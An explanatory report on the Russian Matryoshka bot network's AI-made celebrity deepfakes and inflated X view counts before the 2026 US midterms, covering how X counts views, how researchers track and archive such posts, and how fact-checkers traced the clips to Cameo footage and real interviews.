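# The Matryoshka bot network and inflated view counts on AI-made fake videos before the 2026 US midterms

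## The Matryoshka operation and its 2026 midterm campaign

On 16 October 2026, eighteen days before the US midterm elections, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fake videos on X. The videos appeared to show film stars and musicians attacking the Democratic Party. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), which quotes the Bloomberg story, names Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher among the celebrities shown. Some posts displayed up to 200,000 views after an hour but almost no likes or reposts, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). Researchers who follow Russian activity online traced the videos to Matryoshka, an influence operation active since at least August 2023.

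Both the content of the videos and their view counts are in doubt, and each needs separate evidence. An editor can prove that Julia Roberts never said the words in a clip without knowing whether it reached 200 people or 200,000.

### Some terms

An influence operation is a coordinated, covert effort to shape what a public believes or does. Its covertness separates it from ordinary propaganda, such as a Russian embassy posting its government's view of Ukraine under its own name. *Operation Overload Impersonates Media to Influence 2024 US Election* (2024), a report by the US threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, uses the narrower term "malign influence", which requires a government to direct the effort or at least give it substantial support. Outsiders can often show coordination and concealment from the posts alone, but they usually need other evidence to show that a government is involved.

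A bot is a social media account that software runs, wholly or in part. An inauthentic account hides who runs it or why, and a person or a program can run one. An account can be both or only one. For example, a weather service's account that posts automatic forecasts is a bot, but it isn't inauthentic because it doesn't hide who runs it or why. If a paid employee in St Petersburg writes posts by hand while posing as a nurse from Texas, the account is inauthentic but not a bot.

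In *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections*, Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, describes the accounts as likely inauthentic or "repurposed", which suggests that some previously had a different owner or purpose. Two years earlier, Recorded Future had noticed likely hijacked accounts spreading the operation's material alongside posts about cryptocurrency.

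News coverage tends to call all of this "Russian bots". Experts cited by Combs (2026) in *Russian bots and influence operations 'weren't disrupted by Ukraine strikes'* want people to distinguish between bots, trolls (people who post to provoke) and influence operations. They were responding to claims made after a Ukrainian drone attack, when they thought people started to "see what they wanted to see" in the data.

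Engagement means likes, replies, reposts and similar actions. A view is not engagement, since a post only has to appear on somebody's screen to be counted as viewed. The engagement rate is engagement divided by views, so a post with 10,000 views and a total of 50 likes, replies and reposts has a rate of 0.5%.

### Three names for one operation

Antibot4Navalny, a collective that monitors pro-Russian bots, published the first findings on the operation in January 2024 with the French news agency AFP. English translations of Russian reports sometimes call the collective Bot Blocker. According to Recorded Future, the two described an anti-Ukrainian campaign in which "dozens or even hundreds" of inauthentic accounts pressed false leads on French organisations. The collective named the operation after the Russian nesting doll. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new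 campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) explains that the bots hide behind one another and the false stories pass through different platforms in layers, which makes the source hard to find.

In June 2024, the Finnish software company CheckFirst gave the campaign its second name, Operation Overload, which fits the burden it placed on the people who had to read its messages. CheckFirst identified more than 800 newsrooms and research organisations that the operation had been sending false leads since at least August 2023. Microsoft tracks the operation as Storm-1679 and used that label in its 2024 findings on the Paris Olympics and the US presidential election. The label is easy to confuse with Storm-1516, a different Russian influence operation that was also active before the 2026 midterms.

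### From newsrooms to voters

In its first year, Matryoshka mostly wrote to journalists. The operators made fake items bearing the logos of known outlets, then used emails and social media accounts to ask newsrooms and fact-checkers to verify them. Recorded Future believes the requests are meant to take up the time of people who might otherwise debunk something more important, and to get a trusted outlet to write about the fake, which exposes the claim to readers who would otherwise never have seen it.

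CheckFirst counted 250 fact-checks or debunks that mentioned the operation's fakes, which Recorded Future called a moderate success. Recorded Future also judged that the operation's attempts to undermine the July 2024 French elections and the Paris Olympics had failed to attract significant attention on social media or in the mainstream press. These judgments are compatible because the number of debunks measures how much work the operation made for fact-checkers, not how many voters it reached.

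In August 2024, the operation turned to the US presidential race. Recorded Future collected at least four times as many attacks on Kamala Harris as on Donald Trump. Clips imitating Western media claimed that Harris showed signs of early-onset Alzheimer's disease. The attacks on Trump included a fake BBC item in which the Norwegian neo-Nazi Anders Behring Breivik endorsed him.

On 4 and 5 November 2024, the day before the US election and election day itself, videos alleging election fraud appeared on X. One contained a possibly AI-generated recording of the FBI director, Christopher Wray, telling a New York radio station that voter fraud had overwhelmed his agency. In *Investigation* (2024), DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics unit, judged that the posts "highly resemble" Matryoshka's earlier ones, a slightly weaker claim than attributing them to the network.

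Moldova's 2025 elections gave researchers a better look at how the operation posts. *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections*, from EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, cites an analysis by the collective Antibot4Navalny. According to the analysis, Matryoshka normally works in one of two ways. Either one bot posts a clip and another links to it in comments on major media outlets' posts, or one account uploads the clip and dozens of others repost it to imitate viral spread. In the case Antibot4Navalny described, the network published the same video from several accounts at once, which the collective had seen only three times before in two years. The video was also full-screen instead of the usual vertical format for phones. EDMO separately examined 128 TikTok accounts but could not tell whether they belonged to Matryoshka.

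By the summer of 2026 the network's main target was French. The Insider, an independent Russian investigative outlet, reported in early August on fakes that accused Gabriel Attal, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, of drug addiction and of laundering aid to Ukraine. At the end of the month, more fakes claimed that Attal and Sweden's prime minister were buying children from paedophiles. In early September the network produced fakes about a plan to supply Ukraine with 5,000 drones, and accused the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, of embezzling €700 million. The child abuse theme appeared in fakes about the United States about two weeks after the Attal stories.

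### The videos against the Democrats

The earliest published report on the American campaign seems to be The Insider's *Бот-сеть «Матрёшка» начала кампанию по вмешательству в выборы в Конгресс* (2026), which came out in Russian on 12 September. It is based on 16 videos that Antibot4Navalny had given the newsroom. All of them carried the CNN logo, and most told of a celebrity who had learned something so disturbing about the Democrats that he or she could no longer vote for them. The celebrities included Sarah Jessica Parker, Christopher Lloyd and Julia Roberts. The accusations ranged from paedophilia and corruption to support for "the Zelensky regime", and every video ended by asking viewers to share it and not to back Democratic candidates.

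The posts carried the hashtags #midterms2026 and #AllDemocratsAreCriminals, the second of which was the campaign's slogan. Some clips urged viewers to join a movement of that name, and Graphika found others claiming that the celebrities were promoting it. Graphika describes real footage of the celebrities with text laid over it, while Bloomberg describes AI-fabricated clips. The difference matters to anyone who has to prove the clips false.

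Alongside the celebrities ran videos about individual politicians. Graphika names nine:

- James Talarico in Texas
- Jon Ossoff in Georgia
- Chris Pappas in New Hampshire
- Sherrod Brown in Ohio
- Mary Peltola in Alaska
- Roy Cooper in North Carolina
- Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan
- Joshua Turek in Iowa
- Troy Jackson in Maine

The list covers the same states as the Senate races in *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), the Ukrainian outlet NV's summary of a New York Times report. Several of those races were competitive, so the targets don't look random. The campaign made the usual accusations of corruption and misconduct, and also accused candidates of antisemitism. It claimed, for instance, that Cooper had called for another 12 to 15 million immigrants so that Americans could have cheap groceries.

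The Moscow Times' *Российские боты стали распространять фейковые ИИ-видео со знаменитостями для борьбы с демократами* (2026) presents the campaign, which targets only Democrats, as help for a struggling Republican Party, with Trump's approval at 36% and both chambers of Congress at risk. This is a reasonable inference from who benefits, but it may be too simple. According to Meduza, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the intelligence committees who had read a classified report on the subject, told Politico that Russia could target candidates of either party who support Ukraine. The known Matryoshka videos from September fit the partisan explanation better.

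| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | First celebrity clips appear on X, by Bloomberg's dating | Political Wire |
| 7–9 September | Likely inauthentic or repurposed accounts on X accuse two German parties of electoral manipulation before Berlin's state election | Graphika |
| 10–14 September | Other such accounts, which X has since suspended, post videos attacking the nine Democrats | Graphika |
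| 11–12 September | At least eight posts appear on X, each with two CNN-branded celebrity videos | The Insider |
| 12 September | The Insider publishes its report in Russian; the English version follows on the 14th | The Insider |
| 18 September | The New York Times reports two waves of videos within a week, on X and Bluesky, some imitating CNN, the BBC and the Times itself | NV |
| 21 September | Graphika links the videos to Matryoshka | Graphika |
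| 16 October | Bloomberg reports that bots are inflating the view counts | Meduza |
| 3 November | Americans vote | Meduza |

The first date is less certain than it looks. Meduza also mentions warnings in early September, but the warning it links to is The Insider's story of September 12. The earliest American posts with a firm public date are those Graphika dates from September 10 onwards, though Bloomberg may have seen older ones. The gap is only a few days, but it would matter to any argument that a particular event triggered the campaign.

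In the same week as the celebrity clips, Graphika found more videos in which fake BBC, CNN and Politico reports claimed that the Democrats were staging "false-flag operations" to blame Russia for interfering in the election. Two of them attributed invented remarks to Brandy Zadrozny, a journalist at the news channel MS NOW. Another, with CNN branding, announced that Parker, Lloyd, Roberts and other actors were filing a class-action lawsuit over the unauthorised use of their likenesses. A viewer who believed the lawsuit story would have to conclude that the original videos were fake, so it makes little sense as persuasion. It makes more sense if the operators wanted the fakes to become news themselves, as they had with their letters to fact-checkers, but this is a guess about motive.

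US officials told the New York Times in September that the Russian campaign looked less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones, according to NV. They said this only a few weeks after the French fakes of August and before Bloomberg published anything about view counts.

### The last days before the vote, and after it

In the second half of October, attention shifted to Storm-1516. On 20 October it released videos baselessly accusing Talarico of sexual assault, and one post passed 1.3 million views. Matryoshka had also targeted Talarico, so that figure is easy to misattribute to Matryoshka. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), published on 23 October, deals mostly with Storm-1516. The researchers in it expected more fakes, with a shift to voting and ballot processing around election day. On 31 October, Gordon (2026), in *How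 Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections*, still described Kremlin operations as a current threat.

There seems to be no public account of what Matryoshka itself posted in the ten days before 3 November. This gap matters because fraud videos resembling its work came out in the same period before the 2024 election. The network may have gone quiet, or X may have removed the accounts quickly. It is also quite possible that the few people who track these operations were busy with Storm-1516, whose videos were getting far more attention. The lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that Matryoshka posted nothing significant.

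The operation continued after the midterms. On 11 November, eight days after the vote, The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) described new videos, again sourced from Antibot4Navalny and again styled as media reports, aimed at Spain's snap election of 29 November. The bots spread claims that aid to Ukraine and sanctions on Russia were wrecking Europe's economies and that no election could change this. The remedies they promoted included leaving the European Union and independence for Catalonia.

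### What X counts as a view

The Bloomberg finding concerns the view count that X displays with each post, which X defines broadly. According to X's help page *About view counts*, a view occurs whenever a logged-in user sees the post, whether in the main feed, in search results or on a profile, and whether or not the user follows the author. Authors who look at their own posts add to the count. Repeat views can count too, so someone who sees a post on the web and then on a phone has produced two views. The page says only that multiple views "may" count, so X doesn't promise to register every repeat.

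X's developer documentation uses the name "impressions" for what appears to be the same quantity. An impression is one appearance of a post on a user's screen, and the documentation states that impressions are not unique people. Neither definition requires the viewer to read anything, stop scrolling or be human. If a program opens a post from a logged-in account, that counts as a view under both definitions unless X detects the program and discards the view.

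X counts video views separately from post views, and only video views have a minimum watch time. A user-written fact-checking note from September 2023, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), cites X's help pages for the rule that a video view needs at least two seconds of watching with at least half of the player visible. X may have changed the rule since. Two seconds is a low threshold, but post views have none, so a post that contains a video can collect many views from people who never watched it.

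The second difference is that a post's view count covers only that post, while X totals a video's views across every post that contains it. If five accounts share one uploaded video and people play it 10,000 times altogether, adding up the video's total from each of the five posts gives 50,000 views instead of 10,000. If each account uploads its own copy, the copies presumably have separate counts, and adding them is correct. The operation sometimes publishes the same clip from several accounts at once, so an analyst has to find out whether the accounts shared one upload before adding the counts.

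The eight posts of 11 and 12 September each contained two videos. Each post has one view count for both, so readers can't determine from it which video people watched, or whether they watched either.

The count can also miss real people. Under the help page's definition, it excludes visitors who aren't logged in and readers who see the post embedded in a news article. It also can't include anyone who saw the clip as a screenshot or as a copy on another platform. These omissions might matter quite a lot for a post that nobody has tampered with. But if bots supplied most of a post's 200,000 views, the omissions are probably small compared with the number of views the bots added.

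## Finding the posts and recording how they spread

Few real people share Matryoshka's posts, so they are hard to come across by accident. The people who find them usually already know the operation's habits and search for those. Antibot4Navalny found 16 clips this way in September 2026 and passed them to The Insider within about a day of the posts appearing.

### Antibot4Navalny

One of the collective's leaders described its work in *Antibot4Navalny*, a 2024 interview with The Record over an encrypted app. The leader had studied Russian disinformation since 2018 and was the only person on the project full time, with help from volunteers. The group first looked at paid trolls writing for Russian and Ukrainian readers. In October 2023, it noticed bots spreading a polished Russian-language video that presented the war as a family quarrel. The same bots were soon addressing people in France,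 Germany, Israel and the United States.

Refuting the family video would have dealt with only one fake, but by watching the accounts, the group saw the next campaign begin. The leader cited Brandolini's law, the observation that refuting nonsense takes far more effort than producing it. Matryoshka's output makes this problem worse: in early 2026 the collective estimated it at five to ten fake videos a day, plus magazine covers and graffiti, according to The Insider's *Russia's Channel One airs fake front pages spread by Matryoshka bot network*.

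The group first discovers a new "crowd" of inauthentic accounts, then follows the accounts that join it later. To discover a crowd, members start with a few accounts that look suspicious and search for what they have in common. For example, when the group studied Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that clones news websites, it found a pattern that no single account name would have revealed. The operation's American accounts had names beginning with D, its French ones with J and its German ones with R.

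The collective told The Insider that Matryoshka accounts get no replies, are often old and probably hijacked, post in step with one another on the same days, and show inflated views, likes and reposts. If the group uses inflated counts to recognise Matryoshka accounts, it's less surprising that the accounts it finds have them, and it might miss an account that spread the same fakes without buying views. This makes the claim that most Matryoshka posts have false views harder to support, but it doesn't undermine the finding about any particular post.

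The group's members are anonymous, understandably, since Matryoshka's operators have targeted its X account. But outsiders can't check the members' qualifications, funding or political ties, so the group's claims are about as credible as the evidence other people can inspect.

The group's record on that test is good. AFP publicly endorsed its first findings. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, adopted the group's name for the operation, Matryoshka, and then ran its own investigation. Fecher, Warren and colleagues (2026) at Clemson University began *Operation Overload* with the group's help and documented Bluesky accounts that had stolen the identities of political candidates and university staff.

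A group's good record doesn't verify its new claims. The Insider obtained links to the September posts and reported that they confirmed the accounts belonged to the network, but withheld them to avoid spreading the videos. Most readers therefore have to trust an anonymous group, Antibot4Navalny, and one newsroom. More news coverage adds little confirmation. The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written comparison of 18 outlets, concludes that every newsroom that ran the story relied on outside researchers. Ten articles based on Antibot4Navalny's work should therefore be counted as one source. Graphika's report counts for more because a named company put its own reputation behind it.

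The group's leader told The Record that media outlets rarely pay for research, offering exposure in return for stories instead, and that promotion took up 80% of the leader's time. This arrangement rewards striking findings, though it isn't evidence that the group exaggerates. The leader had also spent no time looking for new crowds for several months. Staffing may have improved since 2024, but a Russian operation with unfamiliar habits could probably run for a while before the group noticed.

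### Two patterns, and how they lead to new posts

Antibot4Navalny found that Matryoshka usually spreads a clip through links under media outlets' posts (the comment pattern) or through mass reposting (the repost pattern). The most detailed account of the comment pattern is VIGINUM's *MATRIOCHKA* (2024), which covers at least 90 rounds of posting. Typically, two or three accounts that the agency calls "seeders" published a fake within minutes of one another. About 30 to 45 minutes later, two or three "quoters" began sharing it in reply to the latest posts of 50 to 150 targets, mostly newsrooms and fact-checkers. They posted about every 45 seconds for several hours. VIGINUM thought people were probably doing this by hand, because the quoters sometimes tagged the wrong person or used each other's text.

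The repost pattern appeared in Sweden a month before the American campaign. In *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*, Nazari and Smirnova describe a seed account that published each video and separate accounts that liked it, reposted it and generated views. The seed posts also tagged media organisations, so the patterns overlap somewhat.

Knowing the routine gives a researcher several places to look next:

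- **The accounts.** VIGINUM found that nearly every quoter later became a seeder, and the reverse. One account took part in at least five rounds between 14 and 28 March 2024, twice as a quoter and three times as a seeder. Anyone who had spotted it under a newspaper's post and kept watching would have seen it publish new fakes within days.
- **The targets.** The quoters seemed to work through each country's newsrooms in the same order. If a link turns up under one outlet's post, the replies to the next outlet on the list are worth checking.
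- **The wording.** In early 2025, posts asked tagged fact-checkers things like "Do you think that's true?", and anyone can search for a stock phrase. The hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals served the same purpose in 2026.
- **Telegram.** VIGINUM traced most of the fakes to Russian-language Telegram channels that had carried them before X did. The order isn't fixed, though. In January 2026, according to Antibot4Navalny, fake French front pages started with the network's accounts and only then reached Telegram and Russian state television.

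Watching accounts may be getting less useful. By August 2026, Nazari and Smirnova were seeing accounts that published or amplified one item and then went dormant, so they couldn't lead anyone to the next fake. Doppelgänger works similarly. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) reports 10,066 posts of one type from 9,184 accounts, an average of about 1.1 each. In such cases, the routine persists: a one-sentence summary, tagged outlets, stock footage with text over it, and a burst of reposts.

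Searching for accounts that follow the operation's routine can also turn up unrelated ones. For instance, the 128 TikTok accounts that EDMO examined in Moldova came from a search that began with hashtags from a DFRLab report about a different network. A shared hashtag is a reason to look at an account, and several shared traits are stronger evidence of a connection, although they may not prove who is behind it.

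### What to save, and when

The evidence can disappear soon after someone finds a post. The six Swedish videos of 18 August were still up on the 22nd but gone by the 24th. X has also suspended the accounts behind the videos that Graphika dated to 10–14 September. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) found in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that between 17.7% and 23.3% of TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, as did roughly twice that share of political posts. The rate on X may differ, but it would be rash to assume that its posts last longer.

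There doesn't seem to be an agreed standard for recording view inflation. The schedule below should suit posts that behave like Matryoshka's.

| What to save | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The post: address, full text, tags, hashtags, exact time | At once | X or the operators may delete it |
| The account: name, ID number, creation date, followers, picture, older posts | At once | Older posts can reveal a hijacked account, and the operators can wipe them |
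| The video: the file itself and the address of the upload | At once | Tests for fabrication need the best copy, and a shared upload affects the video's view total |
| Views, likes, replies and reposts, as separate figures | Every minute or two for two hours, then hourly for a day, then daily | The speed of the rise and the plateau are visible only in a series |
| The accounts that reposted, replied or linked to it | In the first hours and again the next day | X may suspend them |

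A copy on an independent archiving site is better than a screenshot, which anyone can fake. VIGINUM and DFRLab both cite archived copies of posts, so readers can check the evidence after X deletes the original. An archived copy may not include the video, so the video file needs to be saved separately. The text should be kept exactly as posted, including spelling mistakes, because VIGINUM's view that people ran the quoters by hand rested partly on missing spaces and misplaced tags.

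The counts of likes, replies and reposts need to be separate because a total can hide an odd split between them. In November 2024, DFRLab found an election-fraud video with 291 likes but no replies or reposts. That split looks wrong, but the engagement rate alone would make the post look popular. It was above 4%, since none of the videos in that batch had reached 7,000 views. DFRLab learned more by opening the lists of accounts that had reposted similar posts. Nearly all of those accounts appeared to belong to a bot network.

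The most important thing to record is how the view count changes over time. The Matryoshka posts that showed 200,000 views after an hour then plateaued, according to Antibot4Navalny, whose finding The Stochastic Parrot relays from the Indian outlet Moneycontrol. Suppose an honest post climbs to 200,000 views over five days as people share it. Screenshots taken on the sixth day would show the same number for both, because X's public page displays only the current total. They can't show inflation, since the posts might differ only in how they reached that total. Hourly readings would help little, because they would go from zero to 200,000 without showing whether the views came steadily or in a few sudden blocks.

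A late screenshot still records the ratio of engagement to views, but that ratio may have changed since the post first spread. Nazari and Smirnova report that X restricts parts of the reposting networks while often leaving the seed accounts alone. If those reposts drop out of the count, a post that had 300 of them on the first evening could show far fewer a week later, and someone who saw only the later figure would misjudge how the operation worked.

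The main difficulty is starting to record views within minutes of a clip being posted. Under the comment pattern, a journalist who finds a clip through a link under a newspaper's post is already at least half an hour late, going by VIGINUM's timings. If the view count peaks within an hour, much of the rise is over by then. An outlet that the seed account tags directly could in principle start recording immediately. Newsrooms that treat these tags as spam are therefore ignoring the earliest warning anyone outside X gets, though a busy news desk can't reasonably be expected to log view counts every time a stranger tags it.

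### What outsiders can see in 2026

Recording eight known posts takes little work, but access to X's data matters for finding more. Researchers used to search Twitter at scale through its API, an interface that lets programs request data. Antibot4Navalny used this data for machine learning until the company ended free access, and the group was still struggling to recover in 2024.

X then sold access in tiers. NetLab UFRJ's *X/Twitter*, an assessment by a university laboratory in Rio de Janeiro, lists 100 posts a month for free, 15,000 for $200 and a million for $5,000. Logging the same eight posts every minute would use up the free allowance in about 13 minutes, if X counts each repeated request. The $200 tier would easily cover that job, but not a wide search for unknown accounts. In April 2026, X replaced the $200 plan with pay-per-use pricing (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level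 API plan with a pay-per-use model*). NetLab UFRJ thought this might cost some users even more.

The loss of the platform's disclosures was probably more serious. Twitter used to give outside researchers sets of posts from the covert networks it removed. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, recalls six such sets about the 2022 midterms, from Chinese and Iranian networks. They contained 705,864 tweets, about 84% of which had no likes. Researchers searching from outside tend to find the posts that somebody noticed and miss the rest, which makes an operation look more successful than it was.

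DiResta worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024 and then closed under what she describes as political pressure. She has a stake in the argument, but her example from 2026 is fair. X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. It disclosed little else, so outsiders couldn't tell what the rest had been doing.

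When rumours spread in October that Ukrainian strikes had silenced Russia's bots, much of the evidence was users' impressions that social media had become more pleasant. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, compared these anecdotes with measurements, including Antibot4Navalny's.

Researchers can still read public posts, the counts beside them and the profiles of the accounts involved. They can also pay for X's API or for commercial monitoring tools. Nazari and Smirnova used one such tool, Meltwater, to get figures for the Swedish posts, which had between 133,000 and 211,000 views each. They say parts of Matryoshka can be tracked through the API. But only X can see the IP addresses, login patterns and devices behind an account, and these would be among the best evidence of who or what produced the views.

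European law may widen access to X's data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* explains that researchers who want public data do not need to belong to an institution or be based in the EU. A volunteer group could qualify in principle, though an anonymous one would presumably have to tell X who its members are. A Berlin court has confirmed that researchers can sue for access where they are based, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*.

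In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. X promised free API access, faster decisions on applications, and terms stating that its contracts do not forbid eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public pages. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X could still block scraping by technical means, and that nobody has defined the "appropriate volumes" of data it must provide. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) cites a tracker of applications in which X had not granted any researcher direct access before the plan.

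X has six months to carry out the plan, so its deadline falls in January 2027, more than two months after the midterms. Even with generous access from then on, researchers may not be able to recover posts that X deleted in September, and they won't be able to tell from a current view total how a post gained its views in the first hour.

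## Showing that the videos are fabricated

A researcher who has a saved copy of a video can test whether a celebrity ever said the words, even after X has deleted the post. The September clips are fairly easy to disprove because their makers reused footage that anyone can still find online. Claims about candidates can take much longer to disprove, since there may be no original recording to compare them with.

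### How the clips are built

A typical clip opens with a few seconds of a real actor talking to the camera. The voice resembles the actor's, but the words are fabricated. Captioned footage of politicians or other celebrities follows, and a news organisation's logo appears in the corner. The CNN-branded clips that The Insider described ended with a call to share the video and not to vote for Democrats. Cutting away from the actor early probably saves the operators work, because they have to match the lips to the fabricated words for only a few seconds.

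Much of the footage comes from Cameo, a website where fans pay celebrities to record short personal messages. Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site, traces six clips to Cameo in two articles published the same day, three in *FAKE New York Times Videos Of Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris, Sean Astin* (2026) and three in *FAKE New York Times Videos Of Leonardo DiCaprio, Eric Braeden, Other Celebs* (2026). Cameo videos suit a forger because the celebrity usually faces the camera and speaks informally to someone the viewer can't see, so the same footage could go with almost any message. Each video also provides the voice sample that a voice-cloning program needs.

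Russian operators had used such sites before. The Record's *Russia doctors custom videos by US actors to create anti-Ukraine propaganda* describes an earlier campaign in which Microsoft found seven such videos. American actors and others had apparently agreed to record a message pleading with someone called "Vladimir" to get help for substance abuse, and a Russia-aligned group used the recordings to portray Ukraine's president as a drug addict. If the actors spoke those words themselves, a test for cloned speech would not have exposed the deception. With the 2026 method, the operators can take any video from a public Cameo feed and replace the sound, so they don't have to trick anyone into recording a message or place an order that Cameo might be able to trace.

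The fact checks may explain why Graphika and Bloomberg described the celebrity clips differently. Lead Stories found false audio and captions on the Milano, Harris and Astin footage, but only false captions on an interview with Taylor Swift. APA, the Austrian national news agency, says in its fact check *Verfälschte Kurzvideos kursieren vor US-Midterms* (2026) that AI was used to manipulate clips in which celebrities seem to give voting advice.

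Accounts differ slightly on how the voices in the CNN-branded clips were made. Lautman (2026), in *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms*, writes that the operators manipulated the audio. Shalev (2026), in *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting*, quotes Lautman but says that the operators cloned Parker's voice. Both are commentators' newsletters. Lead Stories says only that the voice in the Harris clip "sounds like" hers. Cloning is the most likely explanation because the operation has imitated so many celebrities, but a human impersonator could produce the same effect in a single clip.

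| Part of the clip | Example | Likely method | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening footage | Harris in a black hat and turtleneck | Ordinary editing of a real video | Find the original |
| Celebrity's voice | "Braeden" says he is joining DiCaprio's campaign | AI voice cloning | Listen to the original's sound |
| Narrator's voice | A report that Fred Durst insulted Democrats | AI-generated speech | Search the outlet's site |
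| Captions | Swift's supposed $500 million deal | Ordinary editing | Read the interview's transcript |
| News logo | New York Times, CNN, ABC | Ordinary editing | Search the outlet's site |

### Tracing three clips to Cameo

On 18 September, an account on X posted three videos with the New York Times logo in the upper right corner. They showed the actors Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris and Sean Astin. The post invited people to join the stars in the #AllDemocratsAreCriminals campaign and not to vote for Democrats in November. Lead Stories published its fact-check six days later.

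The most important step was matching the fake clips to the Cameo videos by what the actors wore. Harris wears a black turtleneck, a black hat and glasses in both the clip on X and a video on her Cameo page. Milano has a black and white top in both versions, with red glasses on her head, and Astin wears a black T-shirt and glasses. Lead Stories could then compare what the actors said, and none of them mentioned the campaign in the Cameo videos.

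Clothing helps to find a source video but is weaker proof that two videos share the same footage. Many men own a black T-shirt, and a celebrity may record several Cameo messages in one sitting, so the clip on X could come from a different message. A stronger test is to play the two videos side by side and check whether blinks, head turns and hand movements happen at the same moments. If they do but the words differ, somebody has replaced the sound.

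Lead Stories then checked whether the New York Times, whose logo appears on the videos, had published them. It searched the newspaper's website for the actors and the campaign and found no such report. This is more informative than a general web search because a newspaper's videos should be on its own site. The result depends on the site's search working properly, which a checker can test by looking up a story the outlet is known to have published.

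The Harris clip contained another claim that Lead Stories could check. The voice says that she is working on a Netflix project called "The Party of Sodom", about dark conspiracies involving Democrats. The Internet Movie Database had no entry under that title. This is weak evidence by itself, since a project can exist for some time before the database lists it, but it adds to the doubts about the clip.

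Finally, Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News, reasoning that such an endorsement would have been major news. That argument is fair for Alyssa Milano but would be weaker for an obscure actor or a remark at a small local event.

The companion check on Eric Braeden, Annie Potts and Patrick Fabian worked the same way, and Fabian's blue suit and green chair are more distinctive than Astin's T-shirt. In Braeden's clip, a voice like his says he is joining "Leonardo DiCaprio's" campaign, and a picture of DiCaprio appears with a CNN logo. Lead Stories matched DiCaprio's brown shirt, and the wall and drapes behind him, to an MTV interview from July 2019. The false New York Times report therefore relied on a false CNN report, and a viewer who looked for confirmation might have found only another fake from the same disinformation campaign.

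Braeden's publicist told Lead Stories by email that the claim was "Totally false". This denial is strong evidence because the clip presents Braeden as publicly recruiting people to a movement, and someone who was really doing that would have little reason to deny it. A press office's denial that a candidate had engaged in secret misconduct would be much weaker evidence, because a politician would probably deny such an accusation whether or not it was true.

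### False captions on real interviews

Two clips in a Spanish-language post of 22 September used no Cameo footage. One claimed that Taylor Swift would support the Democrats and gender reassignment surgery for minors in exchange for $500 million. Lead Stories' *FAKE Captions Added to Real New York Times Video* (2026) traced the footage, again by her clothes, to an interview she had given the New York Times that April. The newspaper's published transcript mentions no such offer.

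A transcript is better evidence than a search with no results because a checker can read the whole interview. The Swift fake is also harder to dismiss at a glance than the Milano clips because the New York Times did film her. Anyone who checked only whether the footage and the newspaper's involvement were genuine would have wrongly concluded that the video was real.

The other clip claimed that Billie Eilish had received $120 million from the Democratic Party. It carried the Washington Post's logo, but the footage came from a December 2024 Vanity Fair interview. According to Lead Stories' *FAKE Washington Post Captions Added to Real Vanity Fair Video* (2026), the Post had published no such story. Lead Stories also searched the Federal Election Commission's spending records for payments from the Democratic National Committee between 2020 and 2026, and found none to Eilish.

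The spending search, unlike the mismatched logo, tests the allegation itself. But it covered only one committee and one name, so it might have missed a payment from another party committee or to a company acting for Eilish. This gap matters little in practice for a sum as large as $120 million, though it would matter if the alleged payment were $20,000.

When Lead Stories searched Google News for the Eilish claim, the only relevant result was its own fact check of the same post. A debunk can therefore change the search results that later checkers rely on, so it helps to save a dated copy of the results early. Counting the pages that mention a claim is also a poor way to judge whether it has support, since some of those pages may be debunking it.

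These two clips are clearly fabricated. They look much like the ones carrying the campaign's hashtag, but the resemblance doesn't prove who made them.

### Checking a claim with no original

On 22 September, another post carried three clips about musicians, with ABC News, CNN and CBS branding. The clips claimed that Fred Durst of Limp Bizkit had called Democratic supporters idiots, that Krist Novoselic of Nirvana had cut off his former bandmate Dave Grohl for being "the quintessential lying Democrat", and that Damon Albarn would oppose the Democrats if he were American. All three ended with the same neutral statement about how many seats and governorships were up for election, which made them look more like news explainers than appeals.

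Lead Stories' *ABC, CNN and CBS Did NOT Report That Fred Durst, Krist Novoselic* (2026) describes the Durst clip as a 56-second report with an AI-generated narrator. The Novoselic clip has no voice, only captions over a slideshow. Finding the original photographs would not show whether the supposed quotation is real, because the photographs aren't presented as showing him saying it.

The check therefore has to start from the details in the story. Lead Stories searched Google News for the Durst insult and for the supposed attempt by Young Democrats to "cancel" the band, and found nothing relevant. It also searched ABC's website for Durst's name over the past month and the past year, and found no results. Forgers add names and sources to make a story believable, but a checker can test each one. The Novoselic clip attributes the quotation to an interview with the music magazine Pitchfork, whose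 archive a checker can search. The Durst clip names someone as head of the Trevor Project, a charity for LGBTQ youth, and the charity could confirm or deny that.

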